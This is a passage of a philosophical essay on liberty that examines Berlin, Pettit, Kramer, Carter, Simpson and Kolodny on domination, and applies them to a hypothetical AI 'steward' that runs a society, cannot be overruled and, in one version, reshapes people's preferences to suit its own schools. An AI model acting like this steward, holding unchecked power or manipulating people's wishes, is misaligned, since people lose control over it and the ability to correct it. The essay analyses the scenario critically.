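Berlin also warns against rulers who claim to know what people truly want. He describes a gradual slide that begins harmlessly, with someone like the driver in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, who feels that the part of her that wants to keep the appointment is her real self. Then somebody else claims to know her real self better than she does. He may identify it with something larger than her, such as a nation, a class or a church. In the end he forces her to obey and tells her that she is free because her real self has chosen to. Berlin calls this a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what a person would choose if she were something she is not with what she actually chooses.

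The educator is a milder version of the same figure. Berlin cites the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who thought that teachers must tell pupils they will later recognise the reasons for what is happening to them. This is reasonable in a school, but applied to adults it gives a ruler an excuse not to consult anyone until he has finished educating them.

Berlin thought that coercing people for their own good might sometimes benefit them and even widen their liberty. His complaint was against a ruler who coerces people and then denies it.

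This warning also bears on critics who say that the contented slave's approval of his life does not settle whether he is free. They appear to do what Berlin condemned, by setting aside the slave's actual judgment in favour of that of a better-informed version of him who would want to leave. Berlin seems to do the same when he says that the tyrant's conditioned subjects are not free, though they feel free.

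But Berlin makes no claim about what those subjects secretly want. He can accept that they want to stay and still point out that the tyrant has removed their other options, just as Locke could accept that the man in the locked room was enjoying himself and still point out that he couldn't leave. A critic who says that people would have wanted something else if they had grown up elsewhere goes further, because he is guessing about a hypothetical life. He may be right, and he is guilty of impersonation only if he treats the hypothetical wish as their real choice. Harsanyi's appeal to informed preferences comes close to doing this, but he was measuring welfare and did not claim that people had already chosen what they would want if they were informed.

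Berlin objects to critics who would force contented people to live differently and call it liberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on Christman's account, too, forcing the devout woman to live differently could never make her freer. So critics may doubt how people came to have a wish, but that doesn't entitle them to impose another. They can, however, remove the restrictions on people without making them change their lives, which requires no opinion about anyone's real self.

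Even this restrained approach requires someone to decide which wishes people formed properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a government might subsidise unpopular activities to keep real alternatives available, using tax money that people would have spent differently. Some liberals prefer to take people's choices at face value, even if that means missing some manipulation, because they see doing so as part of respecting people. Their caution seems sensible when the judge is an official, and more so when it is a steward that nobody can overrule.

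### Version 1 of the steward example

In version 1, the steward has led people to prefer its schools to running their own. Berlin's verdict on this case depends on whether they could still run a school if they wanted to, which the example leaves open.

Suppose the steward banned independent schools and then changed people's preferences until nobody minded. The adaptation argument applies because the ban removed an option that the change in people's wishes did not restore. They may be happier than on the day of the ban, and their average of 9 out of 10 may measure that happiness accurately, but they are no freer to open an independent school.

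Suppose the steward banned nothing. Anyone may open a school, but people have lost interest. If they are as free to choose other schools as before, they have lost no negative liberty, and the adaptation argument gives no ground for complaint. Any objection must rest on how the steward treated them. It shaped their wants to suit its own supply of schools, which is close to what Berlin meant by treating people as material. Applying Christman's test would require more facts. If the steward concealed how independent schools had worked, the new preference fails the test. If people visited several kinds of school, argued about them and came to prefer the steward's, their preference may pass, even though the steward hoped for that result.

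Real cases would often fall between these two. After a generation without demand, there may be no independent teachers left to hire and no buildings to rent, so the option would be legal but unavailable in practice. This could happen without the steward intending it. Hindriks (2017), in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, argues that the constraints that reduce freedom are those for which some agent can be held morally responsible, and that they include restrictions due to indifference as well as deliberate ones. Whether an AI system can be morally responsible is a further question, but whoever set it up or left it in charge presumably can be.

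Version 1 is also where Berlin's weighting of doors causes the most trouble. The steward could argue that running a school plays no part in anyone's plans, so people lost very little when that option disappeared. Weighing doors by what society values would not help, because the steward has shaped those values too. Berlin would need a standard of importance that the steward had not influenced, such as what people cared about before it started, or what human beings usually have reason to care about. The second standard could bring back the expert on other people's true needs, whom Berlin distrusted.

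At the start of the lecture, Berlin says that when people agree about ends, the only questions left are about means, and "experts or machines" can settle those. The steward in version 1 has created this agreement. Its people no longer argue about what schools are for, which leaves only a technical problem that the steward is very good at solving.

### The liberal-minded despot

Berlin has much less to say against version 2, where people's wants are their own. He imagines a liberal-minded despot who may be unjust, encourage great inequality and care little for virtue or knowledge, but who still meets Mill's requirements because he leaves his subjects alone. In a footnote, he suggests that original thinkers and minorities may have felt less pressure in Frederick the Great's Prussia than in many democracies.

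Self-government may still protect liberty better on the whole, but Berlin treats that as a matter of experience, and a sufficiently reliable despot would be an exception. He also thinks the wish to govern oneself may be as deep as the wish to be left alone, and perhaps older. People under the steward could have that wish and be right to miss governing themselves, but on his account they would be missing positive liberty. Their negative liberty would depend on which doors the steward left open, and its power to close some later would not reduce the number open now.

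## Pettit's argument that a kind master is still a master

Philip Pettit thinks Berlin was right to count the doors open to a person but wrong to stop there. He argues that the liberal-minded despot's subjects are unfree even when every door is open, because they go through each one only with his permission. In *Sommario per punti*, a summary written for the Italian edition of his main book, Pettit (2000) presents non-domination as a third ideal of freedom, alongside non-interference and self-mastery.

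### What makes a power dominating

The book, *Republicanism* (1997), defines dominating power in three parts. One agent has such power over another to the extent that:

1. it has a capacity to interfere with the other
2. its interference can be arbitrary
3. the interference would affect certain choices open to the other.

The word "capacity" includes the boss who could fire an employee but never does. "Certain choices" allows for partial domination, since a bank may be able to take a borrower's house at will but have no say over whom he marries. Most of the later debate has been about the word "arbitrary".

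In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. Arbitrary power in this sense need not be capricious, so a master who punishes only after careful thought, by a rule he considers fair, can still have it. Pettit (2006), in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, explained what this test requires. The interests that count are the ones people are ready to avow, not the ones they ought to avow, so a ruler cannot pass by citing what is really good for his subjects. A king who happens to want what his people want also fails, because nothing makes him serve them. Pettit contrasts this king with the sailors who keep Ulysses tied to the mast as they pass the Sirens, because they interfere with Ulysses on his own terms.

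Pettit later came to prefer describing dominating power as uncontrolled, a change that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces to *On the People's Terms* (2012). On this version, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains "arbitrary" as "unchecked" and warns readers not to confuse an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference. Pettit wants domination to be a matter of fact, but the second phrase suggests a power to act unreasonably, so people would have to agree on what is reasonable before they could agree on who is dominated.

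The change is partly one of emphasis, since Pettit was already writing about controls in 1997, and in 2006 he wrote that a ruler who is made to track people's interests is under their control. But the two tests can give different results. Suppose a foreign power threatens to depose a king unless he governs as his subjects wish. The threat forces him to track their interests, so he passes the interests test as Pettit first worded it. He fails the control test because his subjects control neither him nor the foreign power.

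A reliably benevolent ruler might be in the same position. If his character is so settled that he could never act against what his people say they want, he can argue that it forces him to track their interests. The 1997 wording does not clearly exclude this argument, but the control test does, because his subjects do not control his character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit held in 2012 that only outside forces reduce domination, unless something inside the powerful party disables that party as a deep-seated neurosis would. Ordinary kindness does not disable a ruler in this way, so on this view it does not reduce his domination.

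There is a good reason to prefer the control test, whether or not it was Pettit's reason. A ruler who can influence which interests people are ready to avow can easily track those interests. In version 1 of the steward example, the steward could pass the interests test by teaching people to want its schools and then supplying them. The control test avoids this result because whether people have a way to stop the steward does not depend on what they want. However, people who had a way to stop it might never think of using it.

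Frank Lovett, who has often written with Pettit, once proposed an easier test, under which power stops being arbitrary when effective, publicly known rules constrain it, whoever wrote them. If a powerful group wrote down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially, Lovett counted that as a reduction in domination, even though the rules still favoured the group. He even accepted that racial segregation under strict enough rules might cease to be domination, though it would remain oppressive. That is hard to accept if the group in power can rewrite the rules whenever it likes and the people under them cannot. For a steward that publishes its rules and keeps to them, the result of Lovett's early test would depend on whether anyone else could enforce those rules.

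### The ingratiation argument

In the 2011 paper that set out Berlin's case of the contented prisoner, Pettit also made a parallel argument against Berlin. In it, a woman faces two doors, A and B, and a doorkeeper can shut either one.

1. Assume that a person is free in a choice between A and B as long as nobody interferes with either option.
2. The doorkeeper dislikes the woman and would shut door B against her, so she is unfree.
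3. If he liked her enough to leave both doors open, she would be free, even though he could still shut them.
4. She could therefore make herself free by winning his favour, without any reduction in his power.
5. That is absurd, because nobody becomes free by ingratiating herself with the person who has power over her.
6. The assumption in step 1 must therefore be false.

Pettit concludes that a free choice requires open doors and no doorkeeper. He also uses the image of a horse given free rein. The horse may go wherever it likes for miles without feeling the bit, but Pettit argues that it is not free, because the rider is still in the saddle.

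Step 5 is less secure than the matching step in Berlin's argument. When a prisoner learns to like his cell, only his attitude changes, and the door stays locked. When the woman charms the doorkeeper, a door that was closed to her opens. If a prisoner talks a guard into leaving the gate unlocked and then goes home, his escape is real, and it is not absurd to say that he has gained some freedom by being charming.

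Pettit's wording suggests that he considers the doorkeeper objection to Berlin weaker than Berlin's objection to Hobbes. In his 2024 chapter, he calls Berlin's objection "devastating" but says the doorkeeper exposes only a "significant weakness" in Berlin's theory. He also accepts that Berlin's theory is recognisably a theory of freedom, and prefers his own because it makes freedom a more demanding and more important ideal. If so, step 5 is a judgement about which freedom is worth caring about, and someone could reject it without contradiction.

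The argument also gets some of its force from the word "ingratiation", which suggests flattery. The case feels different without it. Suppose a kind doorkeeper works on Tuesdays and a hostile one on Wednesdays, and the woman has never flattered either. Berlin could say without embarrassment that she is free to use door B on Tuesdays, much as people are free to visit a museum on the days it opens.

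A better defence of Pettit compares two favours the doorkeeper might do her. He could promise to keep the door open, or he could give her the only key. She might charm him into either, but once she has the key she no longer needs to charm him. Most people would rather have the key, and Pettit can explain why. Berlin's defender has to say that the key is only insurance against a change of mood, which is a reasonable answer where moods change. The two views clearly disagree only if the doorkeeper is certain never to shut the door, and few people have firm intuitions about that kind of certainty.

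Berlin may have been closer to Pettit than his official theory allows. Pettit cites Berlin's statement that freedom requires some room in which a person is legally accountable to no one for his movements. A person whose doorkeeper never interferes still lacks that room, because the doorkeeper can call her to account.

The example of slavery makes the intuition look stronger than it is. According to Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Pettit argues that slavery is a paradigm of unfreedom, so a theory of freedom that cannot explain why the "lucky slave" of a kind master is unfree must be wrong. But it is hard to consider only the master's unused power when we also know that the law treats the slave as property and that his society despises him. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that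 several features would each be enough to make them wrong. He uses it to explain how he and the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who objects to ranking as someone's inferior more than to domination, can draw different ideals from the same examples. The remark also counts against Pettit, since our confidence that the lucky slave is unfree may come from one of the other features. Nora's marriage and the office job are better tests because they contain fewer distractions, and people are less sure of the answer in those cases.

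### The choices that matter

Almost anyone can interfere with somebody's choices at will. A stranger can take the last seat in a café just before another customer reaches it, but nobody would call him that customer's master. If every such power counted as domination, domination would be everywhere and hardly worth complaining about.

Pettit deals with this by shifting his focus from free choices to free persons. He grants that the domination of any choice may be bad to some extent, but he finds it clearly objectionable only when it affects what he calls the basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society. These include saying what one thinks, practising a religion, associating with others, moving house, changing jobs and owning property under accepted rules. The list varies with technology and culture, so a free citizen of ancient Rome would have expected different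 liberties from a modern one.

Pettit counts a choice as a basic liberty only if everyone can exercise it at the same time, which rules out driving on whichever side of the road one likes. People must also be able to enjoy the choice while others are making it. Speaking to an assembly whenever one wishes fails this condition, because people don't enjoy giving a speech while everyone else is speaking. Laws and customs turn such a choice into one that people can share, as rules of debate do for speaking. The liberties can be fairly general, so a person who is free to communicate her views does not need a separate liberty to criticise the road scheme.

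On Pettit's account, a free person has an adequate range of such choices and adequate protection in making them, and has both equally with other citizens. Pettit quotes Cicero's view that unequal liberty is not liberty at all. This equality concerns people's standing toward one another, and it allows some differences in wealth. Two citizens can be equally free to travel even if one takes the bus and the other has a private plane. But Pettit expects that a society would need much redistribution before the bus rider had nothing to fear from the plane owner.

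### Power that nobody notices

A person can be dominated in this sense without knowing it. Pettit considers someone who learns only afterwards that, for a time, another agent had the power to interfere in her basic liberties. He thinks she will recognise that she was badly placed at the time and was not fully free.

Suppose a tenant learns, after moving out, that her old landlord could legally have evicted her at an hour's notice. He never mentioned it or thought of doing it, and she was happy there. She might naturally say that she had been less secure than she believed, but she might say the same on learning that her car had had faulty brakes, and a car does not dominate its driver. Pettit's answer is that she ran a risk in both cases and has reason to mind it in proportion to how likely the harm was. In the landlord's case she also has a second reason, which does not weaken as the harm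 becomes less likely, because another person could decide whether she kept her home. The example supports Pettit only if she still has that second reason once she is sure that the landlord would never have evicted her. Her shock on finding out cannot show that she does, because fear of what might have happened would produce the same shock.

Pettit argues that an agent unaware of its means of interfering is not yet able to interfere, so the powerful party must know of those means, though the dominated party need not. If the landlord had never read the lease, he would have had the means to dominate but not the power. A master could be innocent in this way, but not if he knows the law.

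People can also know about a power and see nothing wrong with it. Pettit describes a society in which a widely shared religious belief supports husbands' domination of their wives, and people are not disposed to avow any common interest in ending it. He concludes that the wives are still dominated but that the state has no authority to intervene, because a republican state may act only on interests that its citizens are ready to avow. So on his theory, contentment with a master can protect him by denying others the authority to remove him, but it does not make him any less a master.

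### Looking others in the eye

Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough. People have enough protection in their basic liberties when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that a power to interfere might inspire.

The test does not require perfect safety. Some interference does so little harm that nobody needs protection from it. In other cases, social pressure may protect people in place of law. A rich man may refrain from making his neighbour's life difficult because the whole street would stop speaking to him. If that deterrent is reliable and obvious enough, his neighbour has no reason to defer to him.

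Pettit's test of whether people can look others in the eye depends on whether they have good reason for fear or deference, not on whether they feel confident. A merely timid person therefore passes, while a defiant slave who stares his master down still fails. Pettit also excludes deference that has nothing to do with a power of interference, such as that of a man who wants a woman to like him. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who applies Pettit's theory to friendly superintelligent AI, mistakenly treats the test as one of feeling. If he were right, sincerely contented people would have little trouble passing.

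The contented slave therefore fails as well. He looks his master in the eye every morning and wishes him well, but he depends on the master's goodwill for his home, his work and his company. That gives him a good reason to keep the master pleased, whether or not he ever thinks about it. A whole population could fail in the same way and still report an average satisfaction of 9 out of 10. To detect the failure, a researcher would have to ask what happens to someone who displeases the ruler, and who, if anyone, could prevent it.

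The eyeball test becomes less helpful as the master becomes more reliable. If he is certain never to harm the slave, whatever the slave says to him, it is hard to name anything a sensible slave should fear. Pettit can reply that the power itself is a reason for fear, regardless of how likely the master is to use it. But then the test no longer independently supports the claim that unused power dominates, because one has to accept that claim before agreeing that the slave fails the test.

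### Why consent does not end domination

A defender of the master may say that the slave consented to the master's power. Some people have sold themselves into bondage to escape hunger or debt, and a population might vote to put a steward in charge. Consent seems to matter more than contentment, because a person who consents has made a decision about the power itself.

In *Republicanism*, Pettit argued that a power is non-arbitrary only if people can always contest it effectively, and that past consent is not enough. Consent can explain how a relationship began without reducing the power one party holds in it. A woman may freely, and perhaps wisely, take a job from which her employer can dismiss her at will, but he has exactly the power over her that he would have had if the town had assigned her to him.

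In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill discusses the extreme case, in which someone sells himself as a slave. He argues that the law should not enforce such a contract, because the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free." We normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and because a person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chooses desirable, or at least endurable. But someone who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose that justified letting him decide.

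Mill's remark about evidence is especially useful here because the man's signature is some evidence of what he wants on the day of the sale, but very little ten years later. Leaving would be better evidence, and the contract has made that impossible. He loses nothing by having the right to leave if he still likes the arrangement, and once he stops liking it, the signature no longer reflects what he wants.

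The argument applies only to a surrender that cannot be undone, and most agreements to obey somebody are not like that. Mill thought his reasons applied much more widely, but he did not fully agree with Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian statesman and philosopher. Humboldt had argued that the law should never enforce agreements about personal relations or services beyond a limited time, and that either partner should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring the wish to. Mill replied that people who make promises lead others to build their lives around those promises, and may have children who depend on them. Mill also does not show that the man who sold himself is dominated. He concludes only that other people should not help the buyer to hold him.

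Ulysses is a harder case for a republican. In Homer's story he tells the sailors to tie him up and, if he begs for release, to tie him tighter, so he cannot overrule them while the Sirens are singing. Yet Pettit uses the sailors as his model of interference that does not dominate, and most readers agree that they are serving Ulysses. Their instruction is specific, has a clear purpose, and expires when the ship is out of earshot. If a people told a steward to ignore all their later objections, on every subject and for ever, the story would not justify the arrangement, because their instruction would have none of these limits.

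Even if the original vote bound those who cast it, most people living under the steward would eventually be people who had never voted on it. John Locke held in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a man's promises bind him but cannot bind his children. The usual reply is that the children consent by staying. David Hume mocked this reply in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), writing that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by remaining there, although he could leave only by jumping into the sea. People born under a steward that governs their whole society would be in that man's position, even if the steward treated them well.

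When people can end someone's power over them by withdrawing their consent, the arrangement may well be free of domination. But their protection comes from being able to withdraw, which would protect them equally if they had never formally consented.

### Version 2 of the steward example

In version 2, where people's wants are their own, each part of the 1997 definition still applies to the steward. It can interfere with almost any basic liberty because it runs the police and the money supply, among other things. It could freeze a woman's savings or order the police to keep her at home. Nobody can overrule it, so its power is arbitrary on the control test. The steward is also an agent in Pettit's sense. He had committees and companies in mind, but he counts any system that reliably pursues goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. The steward fits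 that description better than most committees do.

This reasoning does not depend on people's satisfaction. The verdict would be the same if their average satisfaction were 9 or 4, or if everyone had forgotten that the steward was there.

Citizens may nevertheless dominate one another much less than people do today. The steward could forbid employers to dismiss staff without cause, protect wives from husbands and tenants from landlords, and enforce the rules impartially. Citizens could then look each other in the eye. Pettit expects a good state to provide this protection, but he also takes up the old question of who will guard people against their guardian, because a state strong enough to protect everyone is strong enough to dominate everyone. The steward reduces domination among citizens, perhaps brilliantly, but does so by making the state's domination of them as great as it can be.

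The steward's goodwill may reduce its domination somewhat, despite Pettit's strict position. He says that domination varies by degree, partly according to how psychologically congenial the powerful agent finds it to interfere. By that measure, a steward that hated interfering would dominate its people somewhat less than one that did not mind. This is in tension with his 2012 claim that only outside forces, or something like a neurosis, can make a difference. He could reconcile the two by counting only an aversion the steward could not overcome. Whether the steward's kindness reduced its domination would then depend on whether that kindness was a preference it could set aside or a limit on what it could do.

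Because of the word "nearly", the people of version 2 also have a reason for deference that is unrelated to fear. Suppose a woman wants to open a radio station and the steward refuses. It will not punish her for complaining. She can ask again, put her case more persuasively, or get her friends to ask, and the steward will listen patiently to all of them. But the refusal stands unless the steward changes its mind, so she would be sensible to study what it likes to hear. In version 3 she could try to persuade her neighbours instead, and if enough of them agreed, the steward would have to give way.

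## Critics who doubt that unused power takes away freedom

The woman who wants a radio station has to study what the steward likes to hear. Pettit attributes this to the steward's unchecked power. Some of his critics attribute it to the more ordinary fact that she cannot get a station without pleasing the steward first. They think a theory that counts only what people can and cannot do already explains what is wrong with most masters. If they are right, even great power does not take away freedom when it closes off no options.

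### The gentle giant

Matthew Kramer, a legal and political philosopher at Cambridge, tests the idea that unused power takes away freedom by imagining a giant who could subdue a village whenever he liked. The villagers could not stop him, but he has no wish to subdue them. In Simpson's (2017) retelling in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, the giant keeps to himself and spends his days foraging and meditating. Kramer concludes that the giant dominates the villagers without making them any less free.

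The giant differs from the kindly master in ways that help Kramer's argument. A master lives alongside his slave, owns him by law, and might take offence at something he says. The villagers have no dealings with the giant and nothing to gain by flattering him, and he would go on meditating even if they insulted him. Pettit's theory still implies that they are unfree, provided the giant knows what he could do to them, because they can farm and meet only as long as he lets them. Some readers will accept this verdict, but it is less obvious than the same verdict on the slave, because the example leaves out the law and the contempt that may have influenced our judgement of slavery.

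The villagers have to guess at the giant's character, which Kramer can stipulate. A villager who knew only the giant's size would be sensible to stay out of his way. On Kramer's account, her caution would not show that she was unfree, because her freedom depends on what the giant would actually do, not on what she fears he might do.

### Counting combinations of options

Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, says that a person is free to do something if and only if he is able to do it. He is unfree to do it if he would be able to were it not for something that other people do or are disposed to do. Kramer cannot run a mile in under three minutes, but nobody is stopping him, so he calls this a mere inability. It makes no difference whether the person tries, so this account avoids Hobbes's difficulty with the locked tennis court.

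Because dispositions count, a master who would punish a remark restricts his slave before the slave has said anything. The slave can still make the remark, but he cannot make it and then enjoy whatever the punishment would take away. Kramer therefore measures a person's overall freedom by the combinations of options that the person could exercise together or one after another.

Suppose a slave can contradict his master or stay silent, visit his brother on Sundays or stay at home, and keep a garden or not. If these choices are independent, he has eight possible combinations. If the master would respond to any contradiction by stopping the visits and taking the garden, the slave loses three of the eight, because he can't contradict his master and still have either the visits or the garden. Kramer's actual calculation is much more complicated, but this example shows how he can answer Berlin's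 and Pettit's arguments without giving up negative liberty.

A slave who no longer wants to contradict anyone still has only five combinations of actions open to him, so adapting gains him no freedom. Neither does flattery. Pettit's ingratiation argument, from *The instability of freedom as noninterference*, does not count the flattery itself, but Kramer's approach does. The woman can use door B only if she flatters the doorkeeper. That is true both before and after she flatters him, so by flattering him she only uses a combination she already had.

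This answer works only if the doorkeeper would react to a lack of flattery. If he has grown so fond of her that he would leave both doors open whatever she said, his power no longer rules out any combination of options. Kramer then has to say that she has become freer, while Pettit would say that she has not.

Few masters are so predictable, and Ian Carter, a political philosopher at Pavia, allows for this by considering how probable constraints are. Goldwater quotes Carter as saying that people under domination can be less free even if nobody interferes with them, because they are always more likely to meet constraints than they otherwise would be. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter defends what he calls the equivalent-judgements thesis, which holds that republicans and defenders of negative liberty disagree about what freedom is but give very similar answers about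 who is freer than whom. Carter adds that the thesis does not show the two definitions to be the same, because they might pick out different things that usually occur together.

The thesis that unused power takes away freedom looks right for most slaves and employees, since people who can hurt others at will often do so, or make it known that they might. The giant is an exception because he could hurt others but is unlikely to. Pettit objects that Carter and Kramer make a slave's unfreedom depend on the facts of the case, when it should follow from his being a slave. They accept this, and also that democracy promotes freedom better than fascism only as a matter of fact. Berlin had said much the same about his liberal-minded despot. The position is uncomfortable but consistent, and it has the advantage that people can check its claims about freedom.

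Two other writers take positions between the camps. Goldwater argues that a master always interferes with his slave, even when he seems to leave him alone. A prison wall constrains a prisoner who sits still, and a law against white paint constrains a householder even before anyone enforces it. This is plausible for slavery, where a standing body of rules confines the slave, but the giant has made no rules. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, proposes that domination affects the quality of people's freedom, not its quantity. On that view, the villagers could have as many options as anyone else, but those options would be worth less to them.

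### Expected interference

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson turned the idea of probable interference into a formula in *Freedom from Fear* (2007). They thought it too late to worry about one's freedom only when the constable arrives, and too early to worry whenever he might conceivably come. Freedom, they proposed, is the absence of probable external impediments. For a choice between two options, A and B, the measure is:

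expected interference = P(A) × P(Int if A) + P(B) × P(Int if B)

P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A, and P(Int if A) is the probability that somebody interferes if she does. Suppose a woman has an 80 percent chance of choosing door A and a 20 percent chance of choosing door B. A doorkeeper has a 90 percent chance of stopping her if she chooses A and a 5 percent chance if she chooses B. Her expected interference is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.73. She can lower it by losing interest in door A or by winning the doorkeeper's favour.

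| | P(A) | P(Int if A) | P(Int if B) | Expected interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| She stops wanting A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| She wins his favour | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

She is no freer when the figure drops to 0.05, because the doorkeeper would still stop her nine times out of ten if she tried door A. She has lowered her risk as a man lowers his risk of a car crash by staying at home, which does not make the roads any safer. The formula weights each option by how likely she is to choose it, so its measure of her freedom again depends on her wishes, which is the same mistake Berlin made in 1958.

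This is easy to repair by counting the two doors equally, whatever she wants. Her average chance of interference is then (0.9 + 0.05) ÷ 2, or 0.475, both before and after she loses interest in A. But the other result remains, because the doorkeeper's favour lowers the chance of interference at each door to 0.01, which lowers the average to 0.01 too.

Whether this drop is a gain in freedom depends on how she keeps his favour. If she has to keep flattering him, the figures leave out the option of using each door without flattery, for which the old chances of 0.9 and 0.05 still apply. If he would now let her through whatever she did, the drop applies with or without flattery, and someone who measures freedom by probable interference has to call it a gain.

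Pettit disagreed in his reply, *Freedom and Probability* (2008). He argued that people cannot free themselves by ingratiating themselves with the powerful, just as they cannot by adjusting their own wishes. He still thinks probability matters. In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Lovett and Pettit explain that protection should make non-interference as probable as possible in each scenario, including the one where the powerful party turns hostile, however unlikely that is.

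The difference shows in the case of two women who each have to get past a doorkeeper. The first woman's doorkeeper is friendly on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day he is hostile and always shuts the door. The second woman's doorkeeper is hostile every day, but the law restrains him so well that he manages to shut the door only one day in 100. Expected interference is 0.01 in both cases, so the women are equally free under Goodin and Jackson's formula. For Pettit, the second woman is much freer, because her access does not depend on what her doorkeeper wants. Even someone who accepts the formula has a practical reason to prefer the legal protection, because a person's future moods are rarely as predictable as the effect of a working legal restraint.

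### Could everyone be a master?

Some critics object that if a power nobody uses can take away freedom, there may be too many such powers for anyone to be free. *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (Moen 2023) cites seven works that raise versions of this objection against republicans. Thomas Simpson's version starts from Pettit's claim that only outside forces reduce domination, which means that neither moral conviction nor kindness can reduce it.

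Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. None is strong enough to interfere on his own, but any two could do it together. If one wants to interfere and the other two refuse to help, the slave clearly depends on the two who refuse. If all three are benevolent, two would have to change their minds before the slave was in danger, but he still does as he likes only because they let him, and he would still be wise to stay on good terms with them. Simpson concludes that the three dominate him together.

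He also gives the real example of a Dalit, a member of the group that India's caste system treats as untouchable, drawing water from a well that higher castes use. Within living memory, mobs have lynched Dalits for this. Suppose everyone in the village has since come to reject caste, and the man no longer thinks about the danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and under Pettit's rule convictions do not count, so the man would be as unfree as his grandfather. Everyone who lives among other people, including kings and generals, would be just as unfree, because enough of their neighbours could always combine against them. Simpson adds that even a society of saints would dominate each of its members.

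Pettit cannot answer that unorganised groups have no powers, because his own theory relies on such a group having power. He holds that a government does not dominate its citizens if the people stand ready to resist it, and the people are not an organised body like a company. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers who could form a human chain to save a swimmer, and who have that power before anyone has linked arms. If so, Simpson argues, neighbours have the power to attack someone before any of them has suggested it.

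Lovett and Pettit reply that people can lack the ability to act together even if they all want to. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours are strong enough together to overpower her, and two of them would like to, but they cannot do it unless each knows that the other is willing, each knows that the other knows, and both can see an obvious plan, such as where to meet. In a healthy society, finding a partner is risky because most people would be horrified by the suggestion, so the two neighbours are only a potential gang. Lovett and Pettit contrast them with the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. These customers all know that if one of them tells a Black customer to leave, the rest will back him up, so they dominate the Black customer even if they let him stay.

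This reply makes domination much rarer than Simpson claims, but it has strange results. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave of three benevolent masters may have good reason to fear them, since they could easily find one another and make a plan, but they say he fears an ability the masters might soon form rather than one they already have. The Dalit's position is stranger still. His freedom would depend on whether the villagers remember how their grandparents formed a mob, and their sincere horror at the idea would make no difference. Simpson answered Lovett and Pettit in *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

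Niko Kolodny makes the same objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023). If every other person and organisation were set on encroaching on someone, it seems plausible that they would do so, and Kolodny infers that on the republican view nobody can escape domination. Pettit replied in 2026 by distinguishing cases where it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone from cases where it is only possible *that* an agent able to interfere will come to exist. Somebody already has power over her only in the first kind of case, which gives her the same complaint, apart from the risk, that the tenant had about her landlord.

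Kolodny also finds it odd that, on Pettit's theory, a group's ignorance of its power protects people. He points out that the group is likely to discover what it could do. Pettit grants this but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise later. His distinction between present and likely future domination is sound, but it does not explain why an existing power should matter apart from the risk of its use. Someone who thinks that the gentle giant takes away no freedom can accept the distinction and still think the villagers have nothing to complain about.

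The objection also applies to version 3 of the steward example, because people who can overrule a steward might together become a new master over each one of them. Pettit answers that a people can act together only in ways it already has plans for. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. Similarly, voters who can only dismiss the steward or veto its decisions have no plan for persecuting their neighbours. The answer is much weaker if a majority can order the steward to do anything, because the steward would then carry out any plan the majority chose.

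Lovett and Pettit's conditions raise a particular problem for contented people. They concede that citizens may lose the ability to resist a government if bread and circuses stop them caring about its abuses. Nobody could then expect others to support a protest. On this account, a population might keep all its legal powers and still lose its check on the government because it had become too comfortable to use them.

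### Kolodny on subordination

Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. In his view, people object to ranking as somebody's inferior, and he connects this dislike with the pecking orders of other social animals. As Pettit explains it, subordination in Kolodny's sense begins with an inequality: one person has power over another, has more power than the other over third parties, or enjoys more regard for no good reason. The inequality also has to register in their relationship. It can do so if the stronger party uses the power, or welcomes and exploits it, or if the weaker party submits by fearing the power or feeling grateful that it has not been used.

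Kolodny adds that some inequalities are too "tempered" to give much cause for complaint. They may be brief, cover only a small part of life, be easy to escape, or exist between people who otherwise deal with each other as equals. On these grounds, an office worker who could find another job next week has less to complain about than a slave, even if her boss reminds her every day who is in charge.

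If the contented slave thanks his master for never using the whip, his thanks are part of what makes him the master's inferior, so this kind of contentment cannot count in the master's favour. But a person can be content without being grateful. Suppose that Torvald, Nora's husband in *A Doll's House*, regretted the power that the law gave him and never used it, and that Nora neither feared it nor felt thankful for his restraint. She would not be his subordinate. Pettit uses their marriage to show that, on Kolodny's view, Torvald's complete goodwill would solve the problem without any change in the law. Lovett and Pettit cite an earlier article in which Kolodny accepted that a firm disposition not to use a power is enough to avoid hierarchy.

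Pettit raises a further objection. On Kolodny's view, the weaker party can also end subordination, by becoming indifferent or defiant. Pettit infers that the view seems to give Nora a duty to stand up to Torvald and to make her partly to blame if she does not. Kolodny could reasonably reply that people have no duty to do something so difficult or dangerous. But the objection does show a real difference between the theories, because defiance might change how Torvald and Nora regard each other without removing his power to take away her money, which is what chiefly concerns republicans.

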